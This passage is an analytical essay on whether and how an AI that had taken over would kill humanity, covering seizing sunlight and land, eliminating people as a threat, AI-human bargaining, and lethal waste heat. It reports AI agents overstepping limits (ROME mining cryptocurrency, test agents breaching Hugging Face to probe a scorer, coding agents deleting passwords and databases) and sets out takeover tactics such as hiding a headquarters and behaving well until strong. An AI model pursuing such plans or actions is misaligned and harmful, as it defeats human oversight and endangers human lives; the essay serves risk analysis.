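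The same commenter correctly added that the AI needn't cover the whole sun to block the light that reaches Earth. A shade near Earth would need to be only a little wider than the planet. But an indifferent AI would have no reason to build one, because it wants light to run its machines and Earth receives less than one part in two billion of what the sun emits. An AI that put up a shade aimed at Earth would more likely be trying to get rid of the people there, which belongs under the obstacle route.

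Deaths from a Dyson sphere belong to the resource route because the AI would be taking the sunlight to use it. Collectors spread evenly around the sun would block the same fraction of its light in every direction, including toward Earth. Leaving a gap for Earth would sacrifice very little light, but an indifferent AI wouldn't do it.

Estimates of how soon this could happen are guesses. One commenter said they would be "modestly surprised, but not very surprised" if an AI dimmed the sun by more than 20% in under a couple of decades, and thought that much dimming was plausible within a century. On that timetable, many people alive at the time of a takeover would die of other causes first.

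An AI might make fuller use of the sun by dismantling it for its matter than by building a Dyson sphere. *on eating the sun* points out that the sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth and considers using it as raw material for computers. Dismantling the sun would leave Earth just as dark as a Dyson sphere would.

The sun's energy would also make it practical to take the Earth apart. Pulling all of the planet's material free of its own gravity takes about 2.4 × 10³² joules. An AI with only the sunlight reaching Earth would need more than 60 million years to collect that much, while one with the sun's full output would need about a week. An AI could use ordinary mining to reach the planet's outer layers much sooner, but by the time it could dismantle the whole planet, it would already have taken the light that people depend on.

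### Why not mine asteroids?

The imagined sceptic in Soares's post asks why the AI wouldn't leave people alone and mine asteroids instead, where there is plenty of metal and nobody to fight for it.

An AI that wanted to mine asteroids would still start on Earth, where its data centres are, along with the factories and power stations that keep them running. It would first have to build rockets and mining machines out of materials from Earth. People have long known that asteroids contain huge amounts of metal, but they still get their copper from mines in places like Chile. A cleverer engineer could make spaceflight much cheaper, but could also make mining on Earth cheaper.

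Using materials on Earth is also faster than waiting for materials from space. Suppose an AI's industry doubles in size every year as long as it has materials. If the AI waits two years for the first shipment from the asteroids instead of using what is nearby, then when the shipment arrives its industry will be a quarter of the size it could have been. The industry can catch up eventually, since there is far more material in space than on Earth's surface, so the delay matters only if the AI has some reason to hurry.

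Competition would give an AI a reason to rush. Christiano argued that developing a few days faster does little for AI systems as a group in the long run, but may give one of them a much larger share of everything if it is fighting the others. He thought the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover was that AIs in such a conflict would grab resources from people in order to win. Soares doesn't expect long resource fights, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. If he is right, the AI has much less need to rush, and Soares's case for speed depends mostly on the galaxies it would otherwise miss. Those galaxies would still be enough reason for an indifferent AI to rush if it had a use for them.

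The objection that an AI could mine asteroids instead of Earth gets stronger once the AI has moved much of its industry into space. Lifting a kilogram of rock out of Earth's gravity takes about 63 million joules, compared with 9 million for Mercury. One commenter thought Mercury would provide enough material for a Dyson sphere, and that an AI might prefer to keep the useful infrastructure already on Earth. Another replied that using more planets would mean more probes and faster expansion, so having enough for the sphere would be no reason to stop taking planets apart.

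The objection has some force for Earth's rock, but it doesn't apply to sunlight. An AI that mined only Mercury and turned it into solar collectors could still cut off sunlight to every field on Earth.

### What present systems have taken

Nobody has seen an AI do anything on this scale, but there is some evidence of AI systems taking resources without permission. *Let It Flow* (2025) is a technical report on training an AI agent called ROME, written by a team that Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) describes as Alibaba-backed. During training, a firewall flagged suspicious activity on the team's servers. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attack, but when they compared the alert times with their own logs, they found that the agent had started the activity while using its tools. Among other things, it had diverted computing power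 to mining cryptocurrency. None of its tasks included or required this.

Semafor connected the episode with old warnings about convergent instrumental goals. That may be right, but the team's own phrase, "instrumental side effects", is unclear because a side effect needn't serve any goal. In its account of the incident, the team doesn't explain what the agent would have gained from the coins. If the mining didn't help with its task, it is an odd example of an AI gathering resources to achieve a goal.

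Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* says that ROME didn't consciously decide to go rogue, and attributes the mining to reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for successful behaviour. Deep Blue didn't consciously decide anything either, so the lack of a conscious decision matters little. The article also describes the mining as a way to get a high score, but *Let It Flow* doesn't show how mining would have raised the score.

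The motive is clearer in a more recent case. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by the AI-evaluation organisation METR. They concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's automated scorer worked, more than to steal answer keys. Information about the scorer could help them get a passing score. This resembles the first three conditions of the resource route, with information in place of energy. The agents had a goal that the information would serve, they had the means to seek it, and they evidently treated it as worth the effort.

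Both incidents are evidence that present systems sometimes take things without permission, but they are weak evidence about whether an AI would take what people need to survive. ROME used computer time and the OpenAI agents were after information, neither of which people need to stay alive. No agent in either case had to choose between its task and a person's life, and a system that breaks into a company's computers to pass a test might still refuse to starve anyone.

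## Killing people because they are a threat

People could interfere with an AI by switching it off or altering it, fighting back while it was taking over, or building a second AI that competed with it. Killing people to stop them from doing any of these things is the obstacle route.

### Shutdown, resistance and rivals

For the theorem-proving AI, being altered could be just as bad as being switched off. If an engineer retrained it to write poetry, it would keep running but stop proving theorems. At first, only the few people with access to its computers, and anyone who could give them orders, could alter it or switch it off. Killing those people would be a poor way for the AI to protect itself, because others would notice and cut the power. Copying itself onto a computer that nobody could reach would work better, and needn't hurt anyone.

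Karnofsky describes this stage in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes). He imagines AIs that are no cleverer than people but can do anything a person could do from a computer. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first such AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. If the copies openly turned on humanity, people could attack or shut down the few places that held most of the servers. He therefore expects the AIs to look first for a safe "headquarters", perhaps on property that human allies rent for them, and to behave well in the meantime. By "defeat" he means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, so people could be defeated without being killed.

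Resistance during a takeover would involve far more people, including governments, armies and anyone able to cut a cable. But it would end once people gave up or could no longer fight. In his comment on Soares's post, Christiano suggests that weak AI systems might threaten people to get them to back down, and carry out some of the threats. An AI doing this would have a reason to stop well short of killing everyone, because the threats could only work if there were people left to back down.

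The threat that people will build a rival AI would last longest, and it doesn't depend on anyone being hostile. A company that had surrendered to the first AI and wished it well might still train a new model to make money. Peace with people would remove this threat only if they also stopped building AI and the first AI could check that they had.

### People who built one could build another

Soares's second reason for expecting an indifferent AI to kill people is that they could build a rival. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he concedes that humanity alone might have no chance against a superintelligence, but says the next superintelligence people build could be a problem for the first. The first AI could try to protect everything it owns against whatever people build, but Soares thinks taking people apart would probably be easier.

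In a footnote, he considers policing people instead of killing them. A monitoring system would have to find and stop every attempt to build a competitor, while clever people kept trying to get around it. He thinks killing them sounds much easier, and asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?"

One commenter doubted that a human-built rival would matter, arguing that a superintelligence would be much better than people at building the next superintelligence, so it should worry mainly about whether its own successors would share its goals. Another replied that it could have both problems. The first then granted that human-built rivals might matter if AI progress quickly passed human level and reached a limit soon afterwards.

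Whether a rival could catch up depends on whether AI abilities have a ceiling. Suppose an AI's abilities double every month, and people start an equally fast-growing rival a year later. The first AI is then 2¹², or about 4,000, times as capable as the rival, and it keeps that lead while both keep doubling. If abilities stop growing at some fixed level, the rival reaches that level a year after the first AI does. It would then be just as clever, though it would still have far fewer factories and computers. Even a rival that never caught up might do serious damage before it lost.

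Soares writes about the threat from humanity as a whole, but few people could build a rival superintelligence, and they would need a lot of specialised hardware. One commenter thought it would be easier for the AI to destroy humanity's technology than to kill everyone, because "8 billion cavemen" couldn't build a rival any time soon. He added that this might be just as bad for most people, because they depend on global supply chains.

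Another commenter suggested the gentler option of taking away everyone's GPUs, the chips people use to train AI. He thought an AI that had seized all the computing power would face little threat from a later competitor, so there was only a "very narrow range of possibilities" in which the threat of a rival would be its sole reason to kill people. His opponent replied that people still trying to build a competitor would very likely end up "squished".

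Seizing the chips would probably stop a rival for some years, but people who know how to make chips can build new factories. The AI would have to keep watching for new factories, so it would still have a smaller version of the policing problem.

The two suggestions would also lead to very different death tolls. Farms and hospitals can carry on without AI chips, but not for long without electricity or transport. If an AI wrecked the power grid to prevent a rival from emerging and people then starved, those deaths would count under the obstacle route.

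### When killing would be worth it

The choice can be written as an inequality. Let V be the amount the AI stands to lose if people succeed in stopping it or building a rival. Let q be the chance that they succeed if it leaves them alone, and k the chance that remains if it tries to kill them all. Let C be the cost of killing them, including the work they would have done for the AI and the risk that the attempt provokes a worse fight. Killing is better for the AI than doing nothing if

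(q − k) × V > C.

This isn't enough to make killing the best choice, because something else might remove the threat more cheaply. If another method costs M and leaves a chance m that people succeed, killing is better than that method only if

C + kV < M + mV.

The second condition has to hold for every other method the AI could use. The numbers in the table are invented, and V is 1,000 units.

| What the AI does | Cost | Remaining chance that people succeed | Expected loss from that chance | Total |
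|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves people alone | 0 | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| Seizes their computing industry | 10 | 2% | 20 | 30 |
| Polices them for ever | 45 | 0.5% | 5 | 50 |
| Kills everyone | 40 | 0.1% | 1 | 41 |

Killing everyone loses the AI 40 units but prevents an expected loss of 99, so it is much better for the AI than leaving people alone. It is also better than policing them, as Soares claims in a footnote. But seizing the computing industry has the lowest total loss, so an AI facing these numbers would do that and let people live.

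Now suppose people are better at hiding computers, so that seizing the industry leaves a 5% chance of a rival. The total for that option rises to 60, and killing everyone now has the lowest total, at 41. The AI would kill people because seizing the industry has become less effective, even though leaving them alone is no more dangerous than before.

To show that an AI would kill everyone as a threat, one would have to rule out every easier way to deal with the threat, including combinations such as seizing the chips and guarding only the people who know how to make them. It isn't enough to show that people are dangerous, or even that policing them would be difficult.

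### How the motive changes with power

A weak AI can't kill everyone, and trying would probably be a disaster for it. If an attempt has a 90% chance of ending with people switching it off, the AI would expect to lose 900 of the 1,000 units at stake by trying, and could save at most the 100 it would expect to lose by leaving people alone. It would do better to stay useful and wait, partly because it would need people to run its power stations.

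Weak AIs could still kill a lot of people. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt expects less powerful AIs to kill a higher fraction of people, because they would be less confident of winning without killing them. He also counts deaths from failed takeover attempts, which he thinks are more likely if there are many rogue AIs in different situations. If each of ten AIs had an independent 5% chance of finding mass killing worthwhile, the chance that at least one did would be about 40%.

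An AI slightly stronger than humanity seems to have the most to gain from killing people. One commenter on Greenblatt's post argued that such an AI would have to guard against counter-attacks, sabotage and competing AIs. The commenter added that once there were enough robots to replace human workers, killing nearly everyone would make the rest of the AI's plan simpler and easier to predict. The commenter considered this by far the most plausible way for an AI to cause total or near-total extinction.

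Greenblatt wasn't convinced, because mass killing before the AI was secure would make events less predictable and might provoke a stronger response. The AI could instead keep gathering power quietly. He said that in the scenario *AI 2027*, killing people at the end made almost no difference to the AI's chances, and killing large numbers earlier wouldn't have helped. If he is right, an AI would have this reason to kill only within a fairly narrow range of abilities. It would have to be strong enough to survive the response to a massacre but weak enough to be threatened by the people it would otherwise leave alive.

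The commenter also made an argument that is harder to answer. An AI that suddenly became far more powerful than everyone else could spare people at little risk to itself, but the commenter understood Greenblatt and others to consider such sudden jumps the least likely scenario. An AI that improves gradually has to pass through a period when people are still a danger to it. It might get through that period peacefully by taking control a little at a time, but it would also have more time to decide that killing people was safer.

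Greenblatt guesses that, if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, AIs trying to gain or keep power would kill about 25% of people in expectation (about two billion), with a 5% chance of extinction. He puts the overall chance of extinction after a takeover at about 25%, with this cause accounting for about four percentage points. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. Like his earlier estimates, these cover all kinds of misaligned AIs.

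People would pose only a tiny threat to an overwhelmingly powerful AI. Christiano argued that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and face much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being seriously inconvenienced by humanity. He called both this and the energy in the biosphere a "rounding error". For scale, he estimated that a trillionth of humanity's present resources is about $100 a year.

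Another commenter in the same thread said that an advanced AI society could assign several superintelligent AI police to every human, and that these police could also run the places where people lived. He estimated that their upkeep would not take much energy compared with what people's own bodies use.

This is plausible, but it depends on how efficient the guards are and how much energy the AI has. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Five guards per person, each as efficient as a brain, would need 100 watts, about as much as a human body uses. For eight billion people, that comes to 0.8 terawatts, which is about 4% of the 20 terawatts humanity uses today but only about two parts in a thousand trillion of the sun's output. If each guard instead needed 10 kilowatts of computing equipment, the total would be 400 terawatts. That is more than ten times what today's power stations could supply,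 but only about a trillionth of the sun's output.

Soares objects to policing mainly because people might outwit the guards. The commenter replied that the guards would be copies of the "impregnable" systems the AI society already used everywhere else, so anyone who could get past them could presumably get past the society's other defences too. This is a good answer for a society that has had time to build such systems, but it doesn't help an AI that has only just taken over.

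Christiano's argument shows that an overwhelmingly powerful AI would gain little by killing people to remove a threat. An indifferent AI might still kill them, because killing also takes a smaller share of its resources as it gets stronger. If guarding people for ever took a trillionth of its resources and killing them took a tenth of that, an AI that gave their lives no weight would kill them to save the difference.

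### Are coups a fair comparison?

The example of coups moderately persuaded Greenblatt to expect fewer deaths, since they usually kill a much smaller fraction of a country's people than one might fear from an AI takeover. He found coups surprisingly bloodless and said that avoiding bloodshed was often the plotters' best strategy, which he thought would also be true for AI.

The main objection was that plotters generally need people to rule over, whereas an AI wouldn't. Greenblatt answered that the rulers of a country whose wealth is mostly minerals need very few of its citizens. A critic replied that even these rulers need foreign buyers, and that mass murder brings sanctions. An AI that planned to take over the whole world wouldn't need to trade with anyone or avoid horrifying them.

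Another commenter distinguished between controlling the government and controlling the governed. People who plot to take over a government limit the violence because they want both, and killing their future subjects would make victory less valuable. An AI might want to control the government only because the government could stop it.

These objections are strong for an AI that has already won and can run its own industry, but weaker for one that is still taking over. That AI may need engineers to keep coming to work, and, like coup plotters, it has reason to avoid provoking a passive population into fighting back. Greenblatt notes that killing fewer people could help an AI keep human allies during the transition. Coups are therefore some evidence that the takeover itself could be fairly bloodless, but weak evidence about how an AI would treat people once it no longer needed them.

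### Why the two sides might not reach a deal

An AI might also lose less by making a deal with people to remove the threat than by killing them. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) considers why AIs and people might fight even though both would prefer a settlement. It uses a standard model from the study of war, in which two sides divide a pot of resources. If they fight, the fighting destroys a fraction d of the pot and the winner takes the rest.

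Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the pot. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the pot to each side, so both would prefer any split that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6. If the AI's chance of winning is p, this range runs from p(1 − d) to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), and its width is always d, the fraction that war would destroy. (Goldstein gives the upper end as (1 − p)(1 − d), which must be a slip, because in this example it would make both ends 0.4.)

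The first difficulty is that the two sides may disagree about who would win. If the AI and humanity each put their own chance of winning at 70%, each expects 0.56 of the pot from a war, and no split can give both of them that much. A smaller disagreement needn't prevent a deal. If each puts its chance at 60%, each expects 0.48, and an even split gives both of them more than that.

Goldstein expects people and AIs to disagree unusually widely about who would win a war. A score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI ability, doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war, and AIs and people have never fought one. Both sides would also have reasons to bluff. He thinks many people would be overconfident because they assume AIs will always be docile. In the example, people who were certain of victory would expect 0.8 of the pot from a war, so they would concede no more than 0.2. An AI that thought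 it had better than a 25% chance of winning would expect more than 0.2 from a war, so it would refuse.

The second difficulty is that the balance of power may change after the deal. Suppose there is a new pot each year, and a war this year settles who gets the pots for both this year and next, destroying 20% of each. The AI has a 10% chance of winning a war this year but, if there is peace, a 95% chance next year. Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 pots to humanity. If people make peace, they get at most the whole pot this year. Next year the AI can insist on 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 of the pot, leaving them at most 0.24. Peace therefore gives them at most 1.24 pots, so they do better by attacking immediately.

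The AI would be willing to promise people more next year, but by then it would have no reason to keep the promise. If it expects people to attack, it may strike first. Goldstein's examples of preventive attacks include Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor. He thinks AI makes this problem worse because its abilities may grow quickly and in sudden jumps. He notes that the two sides may still be able to avoid war by bargaining when power shifts gradually.

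An off-switch would be especially hard to bargain over, because an AI that agreed to have one would give people more power over it and weaken its position in every later negotiation. Any compromise that allowed a little self-improvement would have the opposite effect, making the AI a little more powerful. These same disputes give an AI a reason to see people as a threat.

Goldstein's third difficulty is about how far a war would spread once it started. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side fights a limited war, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is therefore the better choice for a side only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

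In human wars, obvious lines help to create that confidence. Armies may stop at a coastline or spare civilians because both sides recognise the line and have something to lose by crossing it. AIs might have no civilians or cities, and their data centres might be in human cities. A war could therefore become total even if neither side wanted that. AIs that had learned from human writing would know where people usually draw these lines, so the two sides might have more in common than Goldstein suggests. But people would still have no AI civilians to spare in return.

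Goldstein proposes several remedies, including legal rights for AI systems, but he restricts his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power. He thinks models of this kind don't apply to much stronger AIs, just as they don't apply to people stepping on anthills. The introduction to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* appeared on LessWrong, a discussion forum, where one commenter had always pictured AI doom as this kind of disaster and pointed out that nobody can negotiate with a hurricane.

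Under the model's own formula, people's bargaining power falls towards zero as the AI gets stronger. If the AI has a 99% chance of winning and war would destroy only 1% of the pot, the AI expects about 98% of the pot from fighting, so people can bargain for at most the remaining 2%. That share of the Earth would support only a small fraction of the people alive today, though the same share of the solar system's resources would be far more than everyone needs.

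### From winning to extinction

An AI that had decided to kill everyone might still find it difficult. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American essay by a scientist at the national security research organisation RAND, says that "it wouldn't be that easy". People are numerous and widely scattered, and killing 99.99% of them would still leave about 800,000 alive. The AI would also have to survive without people. One of Greenblatt's commenters thought mass killing might be a fast route to takeover, but still assumed that the AI would need enough working robots, power and industry to rebuild afterwards.

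Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that the AI would not need to hurry. Once people had lost control, they would probably never get it back, and the AI would have billions of years to carry out any plan. It could even make some people kill others. The reply cites historical genocides as evidence that whoever controls a population can destroy it without advanced technology.

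This is a reasonable answer to doubts about whether an AI could do it, but it weakens the obstacle motive. An AI sure of staying in control for billions of years would have very little to fear from people. It might still kill them for their land or sunlight, but probably not in self-defence.

Greenblatt asked whether killing 90% of people instead of 30% would improve an AI's chances of taking over. The same question applies to the last 0.01%. Deaths among soldiers, engineers and chip-makers might remove most of the danger, and the collapse of industry would remove most of the rest. A few hundred thousand survivors without chip factories or a power grid couldn't build a rival AI for a very long time, if ever. The AI would have reason to kill them as a threat only if it cared about what their descendants might build centuries later, and if hunting them down took less effort than checking on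 them occasionally.

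## Killing people as a by-product of industry

An AI that had no use for people's land and faced no threat from them could still kill them through the by-products of its industry. That industry would have to grow without human workers, give off heat, gases and poisons that built up until people could no longer survive, and keep running despite the deaths. A mine run by robots, for example, could poison the nearest town without losing any workers, so the deaths would not force it to clean up or close.

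In his comment on Soares's post, Christiano called climate damage from rapid industrialisation "much more important than the dyson sphere" (an AI enclosing the sun), and easier to believe in. Climate damage would also come first, which supports his view. A Dyson sphere requires industry in space on an enormous scale, while wrecking the climate takes only more of the industry that is already here.

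### Growth without workers

Industry can't grow much faster than its workforce today, because new factories need people to run them. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculates how fast an economy could copy itself if its factories could also make its workers. He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, including directing robots. His calculation is based on US government tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The economy's output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for the time it takes to build things. If it spent half its output on people, it would still double every 20 months.

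Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, got a similar answer by a cruder method. American manufacturing adds value each year equal to about half that of its buildings and machines, so in principle it could reproduce them in two years. They shorten this to about a year because AI would run factories better, though their appendix also mentions "a few years". They think the doubling time could eventually fall to days or weeks, as it does for fruit flies and rats. Those animals show that something with a brain can multiply that fast, but they don't show that a whole machine economy could.

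Both estimates assume an AI that doesn't exist yet, and Binder considers current systems far from it. Even with such an AI, growth would start slowly because there are few robots and few machines for making them. In Binder's model of the build-out, which is based on US data, electricity generation takes about four years to double, then another two to double again.

Some AIs might prefer to grow more slowly, but others could then overtake them. In Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder argues that competition makes restraint unstable. He is mainly thinking of countries and companies, but the argument would apply equally to rival AIs.

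### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate how much this would warm a planet whose industry kept growing:

ΔT = T × [(1 + Q/S)^(1/4) − 1]

T is the planet's normal average temperature (288 kelvin for Earth), Q is the heat from industry, and S is the sunlight the planet absorbs. The same fourth-root rule gave the cooling from a partial Dyson sphere, except that here the planet has extra heat to get rid of.

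Humanity used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, an average of 2 × 10¹³ watts. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, roughly 5,900 times as much. The table shows the warming from waste heat alone as energy use doubles.

| Doublings of energy use | Multiple of present use | Heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.02% | 0.01°C |
| 6 | 64 | 1% | 0.8°C |
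| 8 | 256 | 4% | 3°C |
| 9 | 512 | 9% | 6°C |
| 10 | 1,024 | 17% | 12°C |
| 12 | 4,096 | 69% | 41°C |
| 13 | 8,192 | 139% | 70°C |

After a little over nine doublings, waste heat reaches a tenth of absorbed sunlight and warms the planet by about 7°C. After twelve and a half, it equals absorbed sunlight and the warming is about 54°C. The first six doublings together produce less than one degree of warming, so there would be little sign of trouble until late.

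Balbi and Lingam take their danger levels from other research. In one set of models, a rapid rise of about 6°C was enough to cause a global collapse of biodiversity. At about 12°C of warming, large parts of the Earth could become too hot for placental mammals, including people. At about 42°C of warming, the planet could begin losing its water to space. Warming would pass these levels after energy use had doubled roughly nine, ten and twelve times.

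This simple formula probably underestimates the warming. When Balbi and Lingam applied it to a forecast of the heat industry would give off in the continental United States and western Europe in 2100, they got 0.36°C of warming, while detailed climate simulations had given 0.44 to 0.54°C. The formula also leaves out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warm air holds, which traps more heat. Machines that gave off a tenth as much heat for the same work would delay each danger level by only a little over three doublings.

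The number of years depends almost entirely on the doubling time. The first row of the next table uses the average growth rate of the industrial era, about 2% a year. The last row uses a doubling time of two weeks, which is within Davidson and Hadshar's range for the fastest possible growth.

| Doubling time | Until heat is a tenth of absorbed sunlight (7°C) | Until heat equals absorbed sunlight (54°C) |
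|---|---|---|
| 35 years | 320 years | 440 years |
| 2 years | 18 years | 25 years |
| 1 year | 9 years | 12½ years |
| 2 weeks | 18 weeks | 25 weeks |

If total energy use followed Binder's forecast for electricity, doubling in four years and again in the next two, and then doubled every year, after about 13 years its waste heat would equal a tenth of the sunlight Earth absorbs.

Growth might also speed up. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If energy use followed the middle of that range, starting with a doubling time of one year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months, and the three after that nine months. The planet would be on course for 6°C of warming after a little over five years and, less than five months later, for about 41°C.

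The oceans would delay the warming. Heat equal to a tenth of absorbed sunlight could warm the top hundred metres of the sea by only two or three degrees in a year, so the surface would take several years to approach the full 7°C. If growth were as fast as in the table's last row, energy use would reach its limit before most of the warming had happened.

### Where the power comes from

Solar panels on the ground would cause much less warming than the table suggests, because most of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the planet anyway. They add heat only by being darker than whatever they cover. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, this extra heat is at most about 30% of the energy the panels absorb. If panels covered the whole planet and it reflected no light, the warming would be about 27°C. That is an overestimate, because most of the reflection comes from clouds, which would be above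 the panels.

To overheat the planet, an AI would therefore need nuclear power, fossil fuels or energy beamed down from space. Fission reactors would need nearly five million tonnes of uranium a year to produce heat equal to a tenth of the sunlight Earth absorbs, even if they split every atom. Known deposits hold roughly eight million tonnes, so the AI would have to extract uranium from seawater or develop fusion power.

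An industry that ran on solar panels would run out of land after eight or nine doublings. One that ran on nuclear power would have warmed the planet by about 6°C after nine doublings. Both would put people in serious danger at about the same point, but the solar industry would starve them by taking their fields, which is the resource route, while the nuclear industry would kill them with its waste heat.

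Fossil fuels would do damage sooner, through the gases they release. Balbi and Lingam put the present warming effect of human greenhouse gases at 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times that of waste heat. If people or machines doubled the rate of fossil fuel burning every year for five years, they would release as much carbon dioxide as 62 years of burning at today's rate, which is more than people have released from fossil fuels so far. By the usual rule of thumb, that would add about 1°C of warming, compared with 0.4°C from the waste heat of the same five doublings. The carbon dioxide would keep warming the planet for centuries after the burning stopped.

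Binder thinks that oil would run short once the economy had grown severalfold, but that coal and gas could power growth for far longer, and that the real limit on burning them would be their effect on the climate. He estimates that without fossil fuels, at today's production costs, the economy's doubling time would be closer to two years than one. Over four years, an economy that doubled every two years would grow fourfold instead of sixteenfold. An AI that gave people no weight would burn the coal unless the climate damage slowed its own work.

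Other pollution is harder to estimate because it depends on what the factories make and whether anyone cleans up their waste. Air pollution already kills millions of people a year, even with laws meant to limit it. Filters cost money and use energy, and an indifferent AI would install them only where the smoke damaged its machines.

### A machine economy with no one in charge

Critch and Tsimerman describe how human extinction could happen unintentionally, without a single powerful AI causing it. In their scenario, robots with legal rights join the workforce in 2030 and soon do almost all paid work better than people. They become the world's main producers and consumers, and then most of its voters. In more and more places, covering farmland with solar panels and other machine infrastructure pays better than growing food. Pollution that is toxic to people but harmless to machines rises in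 some regions. The world gives up farming, and within a few years most of the remaining people die of starvation or other side effects.

The starvation belongs to the resource route because the machine economy takes the fields for its own use. The deaths from pollution are collateral damage, and they add little to the death toll because nearly everyone would starve anyway.

The story still shows how an economy could carry on despite mass death. In an ordinary famine, food prices rise, which gives farmers with land a reason to plant more if hungry people have money. The people in the story have lost their incomes, so nobody profits from feeding them. The robots could cause a famine just by continuing to put land to its most profitable use, without hating anyone or planning it.

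The dates look too early. Binder expects robot production to reach tens of millions within a few years of AGI. If production started at 50 million a year and doubled annually, robots would take more than seven more years to outnumber people. A slower timetable wouldn't save anyone by itself, but it would give governments longer to act, and they could reserve some land for farming. The scenario therefore depends on people losing political power before industry takes over their farmland.

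### Wouldn't the AI notice?

A brilliant AI would almost certainly notice if its industry was going to destroy the climate, because the arithmetic is easy. The Soviet scientist Mikhail Budyko warned in 1969 that, at the growth rate of the time, heat from human industry would rival the heat from the sun within two hundred years.

An indifferent AI gives human deaths no weight, so even if it noticed that its industry was warming the planet and killing people, it would change course only if the warming or the deaths got in the way of its goals.

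The AI would have some reason to keep the planet cool, because machines also work less well in the heat. An ideal engine running on steam at 800 kelvin turns 64% of its heat into work when its surroundings are at 288 kelvin, but 57% when they are 54°C warmer, which reduces the engine's output by about a tenth. Chips would be harder to cool, and storms would do more damage. An AI might well slow its industry to avoid such losses, but it would be doing so to protect its machines, which can stand far more heat than people can.

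Present AI systems can notice a danger and still fail to act on it. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave agents office tasks in which every screen looked harmless by itself, so an agent could see the danger only by combining facts from different screens. In one task, an agent has to book a spa session for a client. One page shows that the session is in a hot tub at 40°C, and another shows that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38°C. The general-purpose models from developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba took the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. Those that reasoned first often wrote down the conflict and went ahead anyway. One DeepSeek model did this in more than 80% of its harmful runs.

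The proprietary models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, took the harmful action in at most 3.6% of runs, but most of the set-ups kept the rate this low partly by leaving a lot of harmless work undone.

This is poor evidence that any of these models is indifferent to people. When the user mentioned the danger in a single sentence, the general-purpose models that had done badly went ahead in only 1.1% to 22% of runs. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the safety limits with budget limits, the agents were somewhat worse at respecting those. The agents seem to have general trouble acting on what they read on a screen.

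### Side effects of present agents

Several groups measured unrequested side effects in 2026, mostly in agents that write software. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four coding tools about 7,500 times on harmless tasks. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old file with the only copy of important passwords. Three of the four tools deleted the passwords. Across all tasks, the three tools that act without asking did something outside their task in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the tool and the model. The tool that asks before continuing went outside its task in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs. Qu and colleagues also describe real losses, including a case in 2026 where an agent erased a company's production database and its backup.

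*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents made needless changes to the system they were running on in up to 53% of cases, and altered unrelated files in up to 21.5%. These figures are for the worst combinations of agent, model and task, and many others did much better. The models tested, which included GPT-5, were also fairly old by then.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, got milder results with newer models. They took real coding sessions, had another AI continue them in the user's place, and scored how far the agent overstepped its instructions. About seven in ten of the 900 continuations got the lowest score for overstepping. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a software package made by one of its models had run on 15 real systems during misconfigured tests.

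Side effects that nobody notices are hard to measure, even in real use. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) covers 20,574 real sessions but counts a problem only if the developer objected to it or corrected it. Side effects are also hard to list in advance. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that adds unrequested items to a shopping cart, and recommends checking the whole record of a task afterwards for side effects. The difficulty of listing them in advance leads some researchers to favour impact penalties for an AI that changes the world more than its task requires.

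The deleted passwords resemble collateral harm in that the agent had no use for them, had nothing to fear from their owner, and destroyed them while doing something else. But the agents in these tests were trying to do what a user wanted, and they did better when they knew what that was. On matched tasks, one tool overstepped in 17.1% of runs when its instructions didn't state its permissions, and in none when they did. An indifferent AI, by contrast, would have no reason to turn off its power stations even if it were told they were killing people.

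### Could people survive in shelters?

People could survive in sealed, cooled buildings or underground after the open air became deadly. If the average temperature outside were 69°C, a perfect heat pump would need about 15 watts to remove one person's body heat from a room at 25°C, and a real one perhaps 50.

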